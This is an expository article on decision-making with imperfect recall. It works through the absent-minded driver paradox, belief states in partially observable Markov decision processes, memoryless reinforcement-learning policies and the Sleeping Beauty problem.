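# How an agent that forgets should choose: world states, belief states and imperfect recall

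## The absent-minded driver and the basic terms

The absent-minded driver is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. The driver has lost track of its own past, so it cannot tell its present situation from one it may already have been through. It can choose in two ways. It can compare whole plans by their outcomes and follow the best one, or it can estimate where it probably is when it acts and take the action with the highest expected utility (the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by probability) given that belief. An agent that remembers everything does equally well with either method, but the two methods lead to different choices for the driver.

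*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4. The first leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, worth 1. The two intersections look the same to him, and when he comes to one he will not remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this while he is still in the bar. He may not use any outside aid, such as a tally on the dashboard. For readers who doubt that anyone could lose count of two intersections, the paper suggests imagining the seventeenth instead.

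### The tree and the information set

A decision tree shows every course events can take. It starts at a single point, branches wherever the agent acts or a chance event occurs, and ends each path in a payoff. The sequence of moves that leads to a point is that point's history. The driver acts at two points: the first intersection, where the history is still empty, and the second, where the history is "continue". His tree has three endings: "exit" pays 0, "continue, exit" pays 4 and "continue, continue" pays 1. The world state is the actual situation at a given moment, meaning a point in the tree together with its history.

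An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. The agent knows which information set it is in, but not which point in the set it has reached. The same actions must be available at every point, since the agent could otherwise use the differences to tell the points apart. Both of the driver's intersections belong to one information set, and a plan must prescribe the same thing at every point in a set. He therefore cannot carry out the plan "continue at the first intersection, exit at the second", although it would bring him home for certain. At an intersection he can form only a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the world states he might be in.

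### Recall and forgetting

Piccione and Rubinstein distinguish not knowing something from having forgotten it. They define the agent's "experience" at a decision point as the list of information sets it has come through and the actions it took at each, ending with its current information set. A problem has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same experience. Otherwise it has imperfect recall.

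A gambler who must bet on a coin tossed out of her sight has two points in her information set, heads and tails. Her experience is the same at both, so she has perfect recall despite her imperfect information. The driver has a single information set, d, which contains both intersections. His experience is (d) at the first intersection and (d, continue, d) at the second. Because his experience differs between two points in the same information set, he does not have perfect recall.

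People often lack perfect recall. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, point out that in the middle of a game of bridge most players no longer remember the complete bidding, although it may matter a great deal. An agent can forget something it saw. In Halpern and Pass's match-nature game, chance moves left or right, and the agent sees the move and decides whether to stop or go on. If it goes on, it must match chance's move, which it has by then forgotten. An agent can also forget which of two actions it took earlier.

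The driver's case is more extreme because he forgets whether he has acted at all. This is called absentmindedness. Formally, it means that one course of events passes through the same information set more than once, as when the driver goes through d twice on the road to the motel. The player in the match-nature game never returns to an information set, so that game has imperfect recall without absentmindedness.

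Imperfect recall covers more than a failing memory. The driver might remember every intersection perfectly and still be unable to work out that this one is the seventeenth. It is also unclear whether forgetting belongs in the description of the problem or of the person. Harold Kuhn, who introduced perfect recall in 1953, explained it in terms of what the rules of the game allow a player to remember. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, object that rules can hardly stop players from remembering what they did and saw. They describe the information a player receives separately from the player's ability to retain it, and show that the two descriptions together can generate any of the usual information sets, including the driver's. Separating the two doesn't change the driver's decision, because the same two points end up in the same set.

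### Pure, mixed and behavioural strategies

A strategy is a complete plan for the tree, and there are three types, which differ in whether and when the agent randomises.

A pure strategy assigns a single action to each information set. The driver has one information set and two actions, so he has two pure strategies, neither of which takes him home: always exit, with a payoff of 0, and always continue, with a payoff of 1.

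A mixed strategy is a lottery over pure strategies, which the agent draws once, before anything happens. Suppose the driver tosses a coin in the bar and resolves to exit everywhere on heads and continue everywhere on tails. He then reaches the disastrous area half the time and the motel half the time, for an average payoff of 1/2. As Halpern and Pass note, no mixed strategy can get him home, because getting home requires different actions at the two intersections and each pure strategy takes the same action at both. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of pure strategies, and an average cannot exceed the best of them, so in any problem with a single agent some pure strategy does at least as well.

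A behavioural strategy gives each information set a probability for each action, and the agent makes a fresh random draw at every visit. This helps the driver, because two separate draws can come out differently. Let p be the probability that he continues at an intersection. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, gets home with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². The expected payoff of the plan, judged from the bar, is therefore

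V(p) = 0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where V = 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Since the curve bends downwards throughout, this is its only maximum. The driver's best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3. In the literature, such a plan is "ex ante optimal", meaning it has the highest expected utility as judged before anything happens.

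| Strategy | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One coin toss in the bar | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A coin toss at each intersection | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 at each | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

Under the best plan, he still ends up in the disastrous area one time in three and gets home only two times in nine. He accepts the risk because home is worth four times as much as the motel.

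A lone agent can gain by randomising only if it is absentminded. John Isbell proved in 1957 that without absentmindedness every behavioural strategy has a pure strategy that does at least as well, and Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof. If no course of events visits an information set twice, the probabilities the agent uses there enter the expected payoff only to the first power. The expected payoff is then a weighted average over the actions at that set, so the agent loses nothing by putting all the weight on the best action. Repeating this at each information set produces a pure strategy. The argument fails for the driver because p applies twice on the way to the motel, which gives V(p) its squared term. Conversely, any tree with absentmindedness can be assigned payoffs that make randomising worthwhile. Some ending in the tree requires two different actions at the same information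 set, and if that ending has a payoff of 1 and all the others have 0, only an agent that randomises at each visit can expect more than 0.

Kuhn's theorem, from the same 1953 work, establishes that an agent with perfect recall can produce the same distributions of outcomes with mixed strategies as with behavioural ones. Forgetting breaks this equivalence. Suppose an agent chooses left or right, forgets which, and must then choose again. By tossing one coin beforehand, it can make its two choices match every time, with left and right equally likely. Separate draws at the two stages cannot do this, since they will sometimes disagree. For the driver, neither type of strategy can always reproduce the other's distribution of outcomes, because a coin toss in the bar never takes him home, while any rule that leaves both actions possible at each intersection sometimes does.

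### The conflict at the intersection

Without a random device, the driver can only decide to exit or to continue. The choice is easy in the bar, because exiting yields 0 and continuing yields 1. He plans to continue and expects to sleep at the motel.

He sets off and comes to an intersection. He has forgotten how many he has passed, but he remembers his plan, and under that plan he drives through both intersections for certain. So he gives probability 1/2 to being at each. (There are rival rules for forming beliefs about one's location, but in this case they agree on one half.) He then works out what each action is worth:

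- exiting: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2
- continuing: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1

By this calculation he should leave the highway. But if he follows it at every intersection, he will leave at the first one and get 0.

Thinking further doesn't settle the matter either. If he would exit at any intersection he reached, he can't have passed one already, so he must be at the first, where exiting is the worst thing he can do. He should therefore continue. But if he would continue at any intersection, he again assigns probability 1/2 to being at each one, and exiting again looks twice as good as continuing.

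Agents often make a plan and then no longer want to follow it when the time comes to act, which economists call time inconsistency. The usual causes are a change in what the agent wants or news about how chance has turned out. Neither applies to the driver, who wants what he wanted in the bar and knew there that he would come to an intersection. Yet reaching it changes his beliefs. He now gives probability 1/2 to being at the second intersection, a question that did not arise while he was planning. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, observe that with absentmindedness probabilities may change even when no new information becomes available.

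Piccione and Rubinstein trace the conflict to two principles that are both hard to give up. Under the first, an agent that has chosen the best plan need not check it again when carrying it out, unless its information or tastes have changed. They call this a "quite minimal principle of rationality", and it implies that the driver should continue. Under the second, the agent should maximise expected utility at every moment, given its beliefs at that moment, which implies that he should exit. Letting the driver randomise does not by itself resolve the conflict, because a driver who has settled on p = 2/3 can still find reason at the intersection to want another p, depending on what he thinks his choice there controls.

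The conflict arises even if the driver remembers his plan and forgets only his position. Halpern and Pass remark that most of game theory assumes, often implicitly, that players know their own strategies. An agent that forgot its plan but still knew the tree could work the plan out again at each information set, as long as only one plan is best. The driver's best plan is unique, whether or not he has a random device, so he could always recover it. But once he has a belief about where he is, he lacks a settled reason to follow the plan.

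### Where the problem comes from

After Kuhn drew the distinction in 1953, game theorists mostly ignored games with imperfect recall. Isbell was an exception, and he interpreted such problems in a way that involves no forgetting. He took the decision maker to be an organisation of many agents who share the same interests and act on different occasions. Two agents in different situations may have to follow the same order, either because head office has to keep its instructions simple or because the agents cannot communicate. On this reading, the driver's two intersections correspond to two employees who share one instruction sheet, and neither knows whether the other has already acted.

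Piccione and Rubinstein revived the subject with a 1997 article in *Games and Economic Behavior*, followed by a symposium of replies. The driver was one of several examples, but it drew most of the attention. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, called the example provocative and worth having, but denied that it contained any paradox. They argued that the considerations at the planning stage and at the intersection differ without being inconsistent. Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Joseph Halpern each proposed a restriction on when, or how far, a driver on the road may revise his plan. These four replies all recover the best plan, p = 2/3, from different assumptions. Barton Lipman doubted that there was one true way to model how a forgetful agent sees its situation.

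Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, closed the symposium by agreeing with Lipman. They were not surprised that adding specific assumptions makes the paradox disappear, and they observed that the proposed assumptions differed widely. They also defended the version without a random device, which Aumann and his colleagues had thought not particularly interesting, because they believed the paradox has its full strength there. They argued that rationality concerns choice from a given set of alternatives, and they saw no reason why that set must include a way to randomise.

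## Why a belief about the present suffices with full memory and fails without it

Maximising expected utility at each moment, given current beliefs, is good advice for an agent that remembers everything. Such an agent carries out the best plan even if it never considers a plan as a whole and only asks which action looks best from where it probably is. The same advice fails for the driver because it depends on memory in several ways.

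### What has utility and what has probability

An agent that maximises expected utility must choose what to assign utility to and which probabilities to use as weights. Scoring whole plans and acting on a present belief both assign utility to how things turn out in the world. Home is worth 4 to the driver whether or not he realises that he has taken the right exit, and being sure of his position has no value in itself. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) makes the same point about machines that learn to act: the value of a state does not change just because the agent cannot observe it.

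The two methods differ over the probabilities. Let u(z) be the utility of an ending z. An agent that scores a plan π computes

V(π) = Σ_z P(z | π) u(z),

which weights each ending by its probability at the outset. An agent that has reached an information set X and acts on its belief state gives some probability μ(h) to being at each point h in X. It scores a plan π for the rest of the way by

Σ_h μ(h) Σ_z P(z | h, π) u(z).

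This second calculation starts in the middle of the tree. Events before X affect it only through the belief state μ, so the method works only as well as μ summarizes the past.

### The belief state of an agent with full memory

The usual setting for this question is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for such problems into artificial intelligence from operations research. At each step the world is in a state s, which the agent cannot see. The agent takes an action a and receives a payoff R(s, a). The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′). The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of payoffs, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later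 payoffs count for less. The state here is the world state, which keeps only the part of the history that still affects the future.

Suppose the agent's belief state gives probability b(s) to each state s. After it takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

The sum gives the probability, before using the observation, that the world is now in state s′. Multiplying by O(o | s′) adjusts this probability for the observation, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

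Suppose a pump breaks down in any given hour with probability 1/10 and stays broken. Its warning light comes on with probability 4/5 if the pump is broken and 1/5 if it is working. An agent starts out certain that the pump works, and an hour later the light is on. The agent's probability that the pump is broken is 0.1 before it takes the light into account and 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, afterwards. If the light is on again an hour later, the same steps take the agent from 0.31 to about 0.71. The second update uses the 0.31 and the new reading, so the agent could have discarded the first reading.

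The update requires someone to know T and O. A reader commenting on *The Bayesian Agent* (royf, 2012), a LessWrong post, objected that an agent has only its observations to go on. The reply was that the designer can build the knowledge into the agent. The engineers of a Mars rover, for example, know the planet's gravity in advance and can design for it. They don't know the wind at the landing site, so they treat it as part of the hidden state and let the rover estimate it.

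### Why the belief state is enough

A statistic is any function of the data, and it is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about the question at hand. As royf explains, the belief state is a sufficient statistic of everything the agent has observed for the current world state. It is also minimal, so the agent could not discard anything more without losing relevant information. Since the future depends on the past only through the present state, an agent that has kept all its information about the present has also kept all its information about the future.

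It follows that the best action depends on the belief state alone. With one step left, the agent should choose the action with the highest value of Σ_s b(s) R(s, a), and nothing about the past appears there except through b. Call that highest value V₁(b). With n steps left, the best achievable value is

Vₙ(b) = max_a [ Σ_s b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) Vₙ₋₁(b′) ],

where b′ is the updated belief after a and o. If the value with n − 1 steps left depends only on the belief state, so does the value with n steps left. Two different pasts that lead to the same belief state therefore call for the same action.

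With full memory, good choices at each step add up to the best plan. The value of a plan is an average of its values at the situations the agent might reach, weighted by the probability of reaching them. An agent with full memory treats each sequence of actions and observations as a separate situation, so it can change what it does in one without changing what it does in any other. Its choice there cannot change the probability of having arrived, because the actions that led there are already past. If it finds a better action in a situation it reaches with probability 1/5, the plan improves by 1/5 of the gain. Working backwards from the last step, the agent can make every such improvement and end with the best plan.

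Each part of this argument can fail when the agent forgets. The agent may no longer have the old belief to update, its present choice may affect how likely it is to have reached its current situation, and it may have to act the same way in situations where different actions would be best.

### Inferring the past from one's own policy

In the update above, the agent knows which action it took, so its policy (its rule for choosing actions) does not appear in the formula. It makes no difference how likely the agent was to do a once it remembers having done a. royf derives the update for an agent that conditions on its observations but not on its actions. The prediction then becomes

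Σ_s Σ_a T(s′ | s, a) π(a | b) b(s),

where π(a | b) is the probability with which the policy selects a. The agent has to work out what it probably did from what it tends to do. If it has lost the old belief b as well, it has nothing to go on except its current observation, its policy and its knowledge of how the world works.

Singh and colleagues give an example with two states that look the same to the agent. In state 1, action A earns +R and moves the world to state 2, while action B earns −R and leaves it in state 1. In state 2, B earns +R and moves the world to state 1, while A earns −R and leaves it in state 2. The world is therefore always in state 2 after A and in state 1 after B, so from the second step on, the agent earns +R exactly when it switches actions.

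An agent that remembers its last action knows which state it is in and can earn +R at every step after the first. An agent that remembers nothing must follow the same rule at every step, called a memoryless policy. If the rule is to take a fixed action, the agent at best earns +R once and then −R at every later step. If the agent tosses a fair coin each time, its action differs from the previous action half the time, so its reward averages 0.

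| Agent | First payoff | Each later payoff | Discounted total with R = 1, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | +R | +R | 10 |
| Alternates A and B | +R or −R | +R | 10 or 8 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 0 on average | 0 on average | 0 |
| Always takes the same action | +R or −R | −R | −8 or −10 |

Even with a lucky start, an agent with a fixed action falls 2γR/(1 − γ) short of one that sees the state (18 in the table). Since R can be arbitrarily large, Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can lower an agent's return by any amount. They were arguing against researchers' hope that algorithms designed for fully observed worlds would do only slightly worse when a little of the world was hidden.

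In the example, the agent's belief also depends on its policy. Let q be the probability that a forgetful agent takes A. After the first step, the world is in state 2 exactly when the last action was A, so the agent should believe that it is in state 2 with probability q. Suppose q = 0.9. The agent is then probably in state 2, where B is the right action, and its immediate expected payoffs are +0.8R for B and −0.8R for A. These immediate payoffs favor B, but if the agent always takes B, the world will settle in state 1, where B earns −R. The driver without a random device has the same problem, because the belief that favors changing the rule is correct only while the old rule is followed.

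A policy that takes A with probability q earns an average of −R(2q − 1)² per step. This average is highest, at 0, when q = 1/2.

### When the state depends on the act

Leonard Savage's theory of choice is one of the standard foundations for maximising expected utility. It can be pictured as a table with a row for each act, a column for each state of the world and an outcome in each cell. The agent assigns the columns the same probabilities in every row, which makes sense only if the state does not depend on which act the agent chooses. A bet on a coin that has already landed meets this requirement, because the probability of heads is the same whichever way the gambler bets.

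Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the driver's belief about where he is depends on the rule he is choosing. He follows the same rule at both intersections, and he reaches the second only if that rule has him continue at the first. Exiting and continuing therefore call for different beliefs about where he is, so no single set of column probabilities fits both rows of the decision table.

An agent with full memory also influences which states it reaches, but by the time it chooses again, that influence is in the past and its belief state already accounts for it. The driver's choice of a rule, however, also covers the earlier intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore tentatively suggest that one could resolve the paradox by no longer requiring an agent to maximise expected utility from its beliefs at an information set when its own actions there affect how likely it is to be at each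 point. That would remove the argument for exiting, but it would leave the driver without a way to use his belief at the intersection.

The agent can also satisfy Savage's requirement by taking whole plans as its acts and using states that describe only chance events, such as how the random device would come out at each intersection. These states do not depend on the plan. But choosing the plan with the highest expected utility in this setup is the same as scoring plans from the bar, so the agent again makes no use of a belief about its location.

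Tied choices also make it harder to define the best policy. In a fully observed process, one policy does best from every state. Singh and colleagues construct a four-state problem in which the agent has a real choice at only one observation. Making one action there more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers that of another, so no policy is best for both. They explain that changing the policy changes both the value of each hidden state and how much time the agent spends in it. To compare policies, they score each one by its long-run average payoff per step, which is calculated the same way whether or not the agent can see the state.

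### When randomising helps

Both the two-state agent and the driver do better with a coin than with any fixed action. By Isbell's theorem, only absentminded agents can have this advantage, because only they can use the probabilities at one information set more than once in the same course of events. The two-state agent's average payoff contains q², just as the driver's contains p².

A clock is enough to remove absentmindedness. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) describes an absentminded player as one who forgets even how many actions she has taken. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes throughout that all players know how many actions have been played. This rules out absentmindedness because players can then tell apart any two points on the same path. With a clock, the two-state agent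 can take A at odd steps and B at even ones, so it loses R at most once and doesn't need the coin. Singh and colleagues noticed this solution but excluded it because keeping track of the time itself uses memory.

Absentmindedness does not always make randomising worthwhile, and a conflict like the driver's can arise even where it doesn't. Piccione and Rubinstein describe another absentminded agent whose best plan involves no randomising at all. It comes to one information set twice in succession if it chooses L the first time, and then moves on to a second information set. It earns 1 for L, L and then L, and 3 for L, R and then R. Every other path pays 0. If the agent chooses L with probability a at the first set and b at the second, its expected payoff is

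a²b + 3a(1 − a)(1 − b).

This reaches its maximum of 1 only when the agent always chooses L. Under that plan, the agent is certain to visit the first information set twice. If on arrival it assigns probability 1/2 to being on each visit, choosing R from then on appears to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. So it wants to abandon the plan, even though the plan involves no randomness.

### Forgetting what chance did

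A plan can also fail when the agent reviews it, even if the agent is not absentminded. One example is the match-nature game, where an agent that goes on must match a chance move it has seen and forgotten. Left and right are equally likely, and stopping gives a payoff of 2. If the agent goes on after a move to the left, L gives 3 and R gives −6. If it goes on after a move to the right, L gives −2 and R gives 4.

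Let x be the probability that the agent goes on after left, y the probability that it goes on after right, and z the probability that it then chooses L. Its expected payoff is

2 + ½x(9z − 8) + ½y(2 − 6z).

Each probability appears only to the first power, as expected from Isbell's theorem, so the agent only needs to compare pure strategies. The best one is to stop after left, go on after right and choose R, which yields ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. The main alternative is to stop after right, go on after left and choose L, which yields 2.5.

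Suppose the agent has adopted the best plan and sees chance move left. Under the plan, it should stop and take 2. But it now knows where it is and could get 3 by going on and choosing L, so it would like to revise the plan. Halpern and Pass note that no single strategy looks best to the agent after both moves, because it wants to finish with L after left and with R after right.

An agent that followed each of these wishes would expect ½ × 3 + ½ × 4 = 3.5, more than any strategy in the game can yield. But it would have to choose L in one case and R in the other, although by then it is supposed to be unable to tell them apart. Halpern objected that if the agent may change its plan after chance moves left and still remembers the new plan when it chooses, the plan itself records what chance did, and the information set no longer describes what the agent knows. Piccione and Rubinstein take the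 example to show that the description of the problem is incomplete. They think a complete model should specify whether the agent can postpone its decisions and how far it can use what it knows now to influence what it does later.

The agent's memory of its plan matters even if the agent never revises the plan. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs after right to −6 for L and 3 for R, so that the two sides mirror each other. Two plans are now tied for best, each worth 2.5. One is to go on only after left and then choose L, and the other is to go on only after right and then choose R. An agent that forgets which plan it adopted cannot work it out by analysing the game again. If it expects to guess, going on is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × (−6) = −1.5, and Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might well stop after left as well as after right.

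### When the best plan survives review

Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if, at every information set the agent reaches while following it, no other strategy for the rest of the problem has a higher expected payoff given the agent's beliefs there. With perfect recall, the time-consistent strategies are exactly the best plans. Their Proposition 2 extends this result to some agents that forget. It applies if there is no absentmindedness and the following condition holds:

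*If two histories lead to the same information set and part ways at a chance move, the agent passes through the same information sets along both.*

The match-nature game violates the condition because the two histories that meet at the final choice diverge at chance's move, and the agent passes through "saw left" on one and "saw right" on the other. A problem in which the agent chooses left or right, forgets which, and chooses again satisfies the condition because it has no chance moves. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* draws a related distinction between a player who forgets her own action ("A-loss recall") and one who forgets something she was shown ("signal loss").

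To prove that an agent reconsidering a best plan partway through won't want to change it, Piccione and Rubinstein suppose that at some information set X the agent would prefer a different continuation. Without absentmindedness, every path through X visits it only once, so the gain at X would also raise the expected payoff judged from the start. The difficulty is that the agent may reach a later information set Y either through X or by another route. The revised behaviour might require one action at Y if the agent came through X and a different one if it didn't, as in the match-nature game.

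The proof first assumes that the agent can tell the two cases apart at Y. This altered problem still has no absentmindedness, so by Isbell's theorem some pure strategy does at least as well as the revised behaviour. If one history reaches Y through X and another reaches Y without it, the agent passes through different information sets on them. By the condition, the two histories cannot have split at a chance move, so they must have split at one of the agent's own choices. A pure strategy takes only one action at that choice, so at most one of the two histories can occur. The agent therefore never needs to tell the cases apart and can use the same strategy in the original problem. That strategy would be better than the best plan, which is impossible.

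Conversely, suppose a strategy survives every review. If the agent moves first, its first review covers the whole problem, so the strategy is a best plan. If chance moves first, the condition ensures that the information sets where the agent makes its first decision contain no later decision points. The agent cannot influence the probability of reaching each of these sets, and the strategy is the best available from each one, so it is best overall.

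When the condition holds, the two methods agree whatever the payoffs are. They may still agree for some payoffs when an agent violates it. For example, if stopping in the match-nature game had a payoff of 10, the best plan would be to stop every time, and the agent would have no reason to reconsider.

### Memory and memoryless policies in machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn high payoffs. The agent usually doesn't know T and O, so it cannot calculate its belief state directly. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (2001) sorts the responses to partial observability into three classes: learning a model of the world, giving the agent a finite memory, and searching for the best memoryless policy.

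Much recent work takes the second course and trains neural networks that carry information forward from one step to the next. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, ask which past steps such a network has to remember. They define a memory demand structure as a set of time steps whose observations and actions predict the next state and payoff as accurately as the full history would. The present step is enough in a fully observed process, but in the two-state problem the agent also needs the step before. One history can have several such sets, and these may not overlap.

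Wang and colleagues use the idea to design memory tests. The usual ways to make such a test harder, lengthening the task or adding randomness, can also make it harder for an agent that already has the right belief state, so a low score might not be due to poor memory. Some of their methods change what the agent must remember without changing the problem as stated in terms of belief states.

An agent can also store information outside itself, as the driver would if he were allowed to keep his tally on the dashboard. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that some other observation came earlier, as a folded page guarantees that the reader has opened the book before. They prove that a history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing information about what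 the agent will observe next.

They also trained simple learning agents to find a goal in a grid of 13 by 13 cells. An agent that could see the shortest path and had 16 adjustable weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. The shortest path shows the way to the goal as well as serving as a record, so this comparison alone does not establish that the agent used it as memory. In another of their experiments, the path formed as the agent moved, which is closer to the driver's tally.

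Other researchers still look for good memoryless policies, and their results are mixed. *The Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* (Loch, 1998) tests a learning algorithm called Sarsa(λ) on four standard problems. During training, the algorithm keeps a short record of recent observations and actions to credit them for later payoffs, but the finished policy does not use that record. The algorithm found the best known memoryless policy on all four problems when the record covered two steps, but on only one problem when it covered one step. In a simulated office with 89 states, it reached the goal 51% of the time with one step and 77% with two.

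Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, had much less success. They wanted policies that were small decision trees, which people can read and check, for uses such as medicine. Such a tree runs a few tests on the current situation, selects an action and then starts again from the top. They show that training one directly by reinforcement learning amounts to finding a deterministic memoryless policy for a partially observed process, in which the agent knows only the results of the tests run since its last move.

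Their test world had four cells, and the best small tree checked only whether the agent was in the left half, moving it right if so and down if not. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found this tree in 3% of runs. When the agent could see the full state, the same algorithm found the best policy in 50% of runs. Both figures are averages over many settings of the algorithm, including poor ones, so a well-tuned version might do better than 3%. But the researchers also tried records of recent steps like Loch's, and methods that reveal the hidden state only during training, and neither made learning reliable. Most often, the algorithms settled on repeating a single move.

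Kohler and colleagues argue that the algorithm fails because the agent's belief depends on its policy. Whenever the algorithm revises its choice at one observation, it changes how often the agent is in each hidden state, and therefore the value of its choices at other observations. To test this explanation, they used tasks in which the next situation is drawn at random regardless of what the agent does, such as classifying a series of unrelated examples. The algorithms consistently found the best tree in these tasks.

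## What probability to give to being at each intersection

Frequency beliefs and trip-weighted beliefs are rival rules for how likely the driver should think he is to be at each intersection. They agree if he always continues or always exits, and disagree if he randomizes between the two. Piccione and Rubinstein define both rules and use frequency beliefs in their analysis, but they also find trip-weighted beliefs reasonable and have no firm view about which rule is right.

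### Counting visits or counting trips

For frequency beliefs, imagine that the agent faces the same problem over and over and always follows the same plan π. The probability it gives to being at a point h in the information set X is the long-run share of its visits to X that are visits to h:

μ(h | X) = P(h | π) / Σ_{h′ in X} P(h′ | π),

where P(h | π) is the probability of reaching h under the plan. The driver reaches the first intersection with probability 1 and the second with probability p, so he gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + p). Under the best plan, p = 2/3, this is 3/5. In 900 trips he comes to the first intersection 900 times and to the second about 600 times, and 900 out of 1,500 is 3/5.

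Trip-weighted beliefs start from complete trips. Each trip keeps the probability it had in the bar, and the driver divides that probability equally among the intersections on it. If the path to an ending z passes through X n(z) times, then

μ(h | X) = [Σ_{z via h} P(z | π) / n(z)] / [Σ_{z via X} P(z | π)].

A trip that leaves at the first exit has probability 1 − p and passes one intersection. The other trips have a combined probability of p and pass two. Splitting each trip's probability equally among the intersections it passes gives the first intersection (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2. The denominator is 1 because every trip reaches an intersection. Under the best plan, the probability of being at the first intersection is 2/3.

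| p | Frequency beliefs, 1/(1 + p) | Trip-weighted beliefs, 1 − p/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two rules' probabilities for each intersection differ by at most about 0.086, when p is near 0.41. Both rules treat the two intersections on a long trip as equally likely, so they differ only over how likely the driver is to be on a long trip. That probability is still p with trip-weighted beliefs, as it was in the bar, but frequency beliefs raise it to 2p/(1 + p), which is 4/5 under the best plan, where p is 2/3.

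*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two rules by their denominators. Frequency beliefs divide by the expected number of visits to the information set, and trip-weighted beliefs divide by the probability of visiting it at least once. For the driver, these are 1 + p and 1. Without absentmindedness, the denominators are equal, so the rules give the same probabilities.

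### Why conditioning leaves the question open

Bayes' rule needs possibilities that exclude one another, so that the agent can eliminate those that conflict with the evidence and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In the bar, the driver has three such possibilities, one for each way the trip can end. Coming to an intersection eliminates none of them, because every trip reaches the first intersection.

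He might instead take "the trip reaches the first intersection" and "the trip reaches the second" as his possibilities. Their probabilities are 1 and p, which add up to more than 1 because the possibilities aren't mutually exclusive. A trip that continues past the first intersection reaches both. Under the best plan the sum is 5/3. The formula for frequency beliefs divides by this sum, which makes it look like Bayes' rule, but Piccione and Rubinstein warn that the similarity is "only notational".

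The possibilities do exclude one another if they include the time. Piccione and Rubinstein show this with another example, and their method carries over to the driver. Divide the night into two periods and let an instance be a kind of trip together with a period. Suppose he initially treats the periods as equally likely:

- he leaves at the first exit, and it is period 1: (1 − p)/2
- he leaves at the first exit, and it is period 2: (1 − p)/2
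- he continues at the first exit, and it is period 1: p/2
- he continues at the first exit, and it is period 2: p/2

When the driver finds himself at an intersection, he can rule out the second instance, in which he is already off the highway. The probabilities of the remaining three instances add up to (1 + p)/2, and period 1 accounts for 1/2 of that. Ordinary conditioning therefore gives him a probability of 1/(1 + p) of being at the first intersection, which is the frequency value.

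However, the result depends on the driver's starting probabilities. Another driver might count only instances at an intersection and divide each trip's probability among those. He then has no instances to rule out, and his probability of being at the first intersection is 1 − p/2. Both drivers condition correctly, so conditioning cannot show which of them had the right starting probabilities.

### Sleeping Beauty

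Philosophers have mostly argued about a simpler case, the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Conitzer describes in the lecture slides *Sleeping Beauty and games of imperfect recall*. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, put her back to sleep and wake her again on Tuesday. Drugs keep her from remembering the first awakening or knowing what day it is, but she remembers the rules. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

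Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 article has an example with the same structure but no story. Chance picks one of two branches with equal probability, and the agent visits an information set once on one branch and twice on the other. Frequency beliefs give each of the three points 1/3. Trip-weighted beliefs give 1/2 to the lone point and 1/4 to each of the other two. Adam Elga argued in 2000 that Beauty should give heads 1/3, and David Lewis replied in 2001 that she should give it 1/2. Their followers are called thirders and halfers, respectively.

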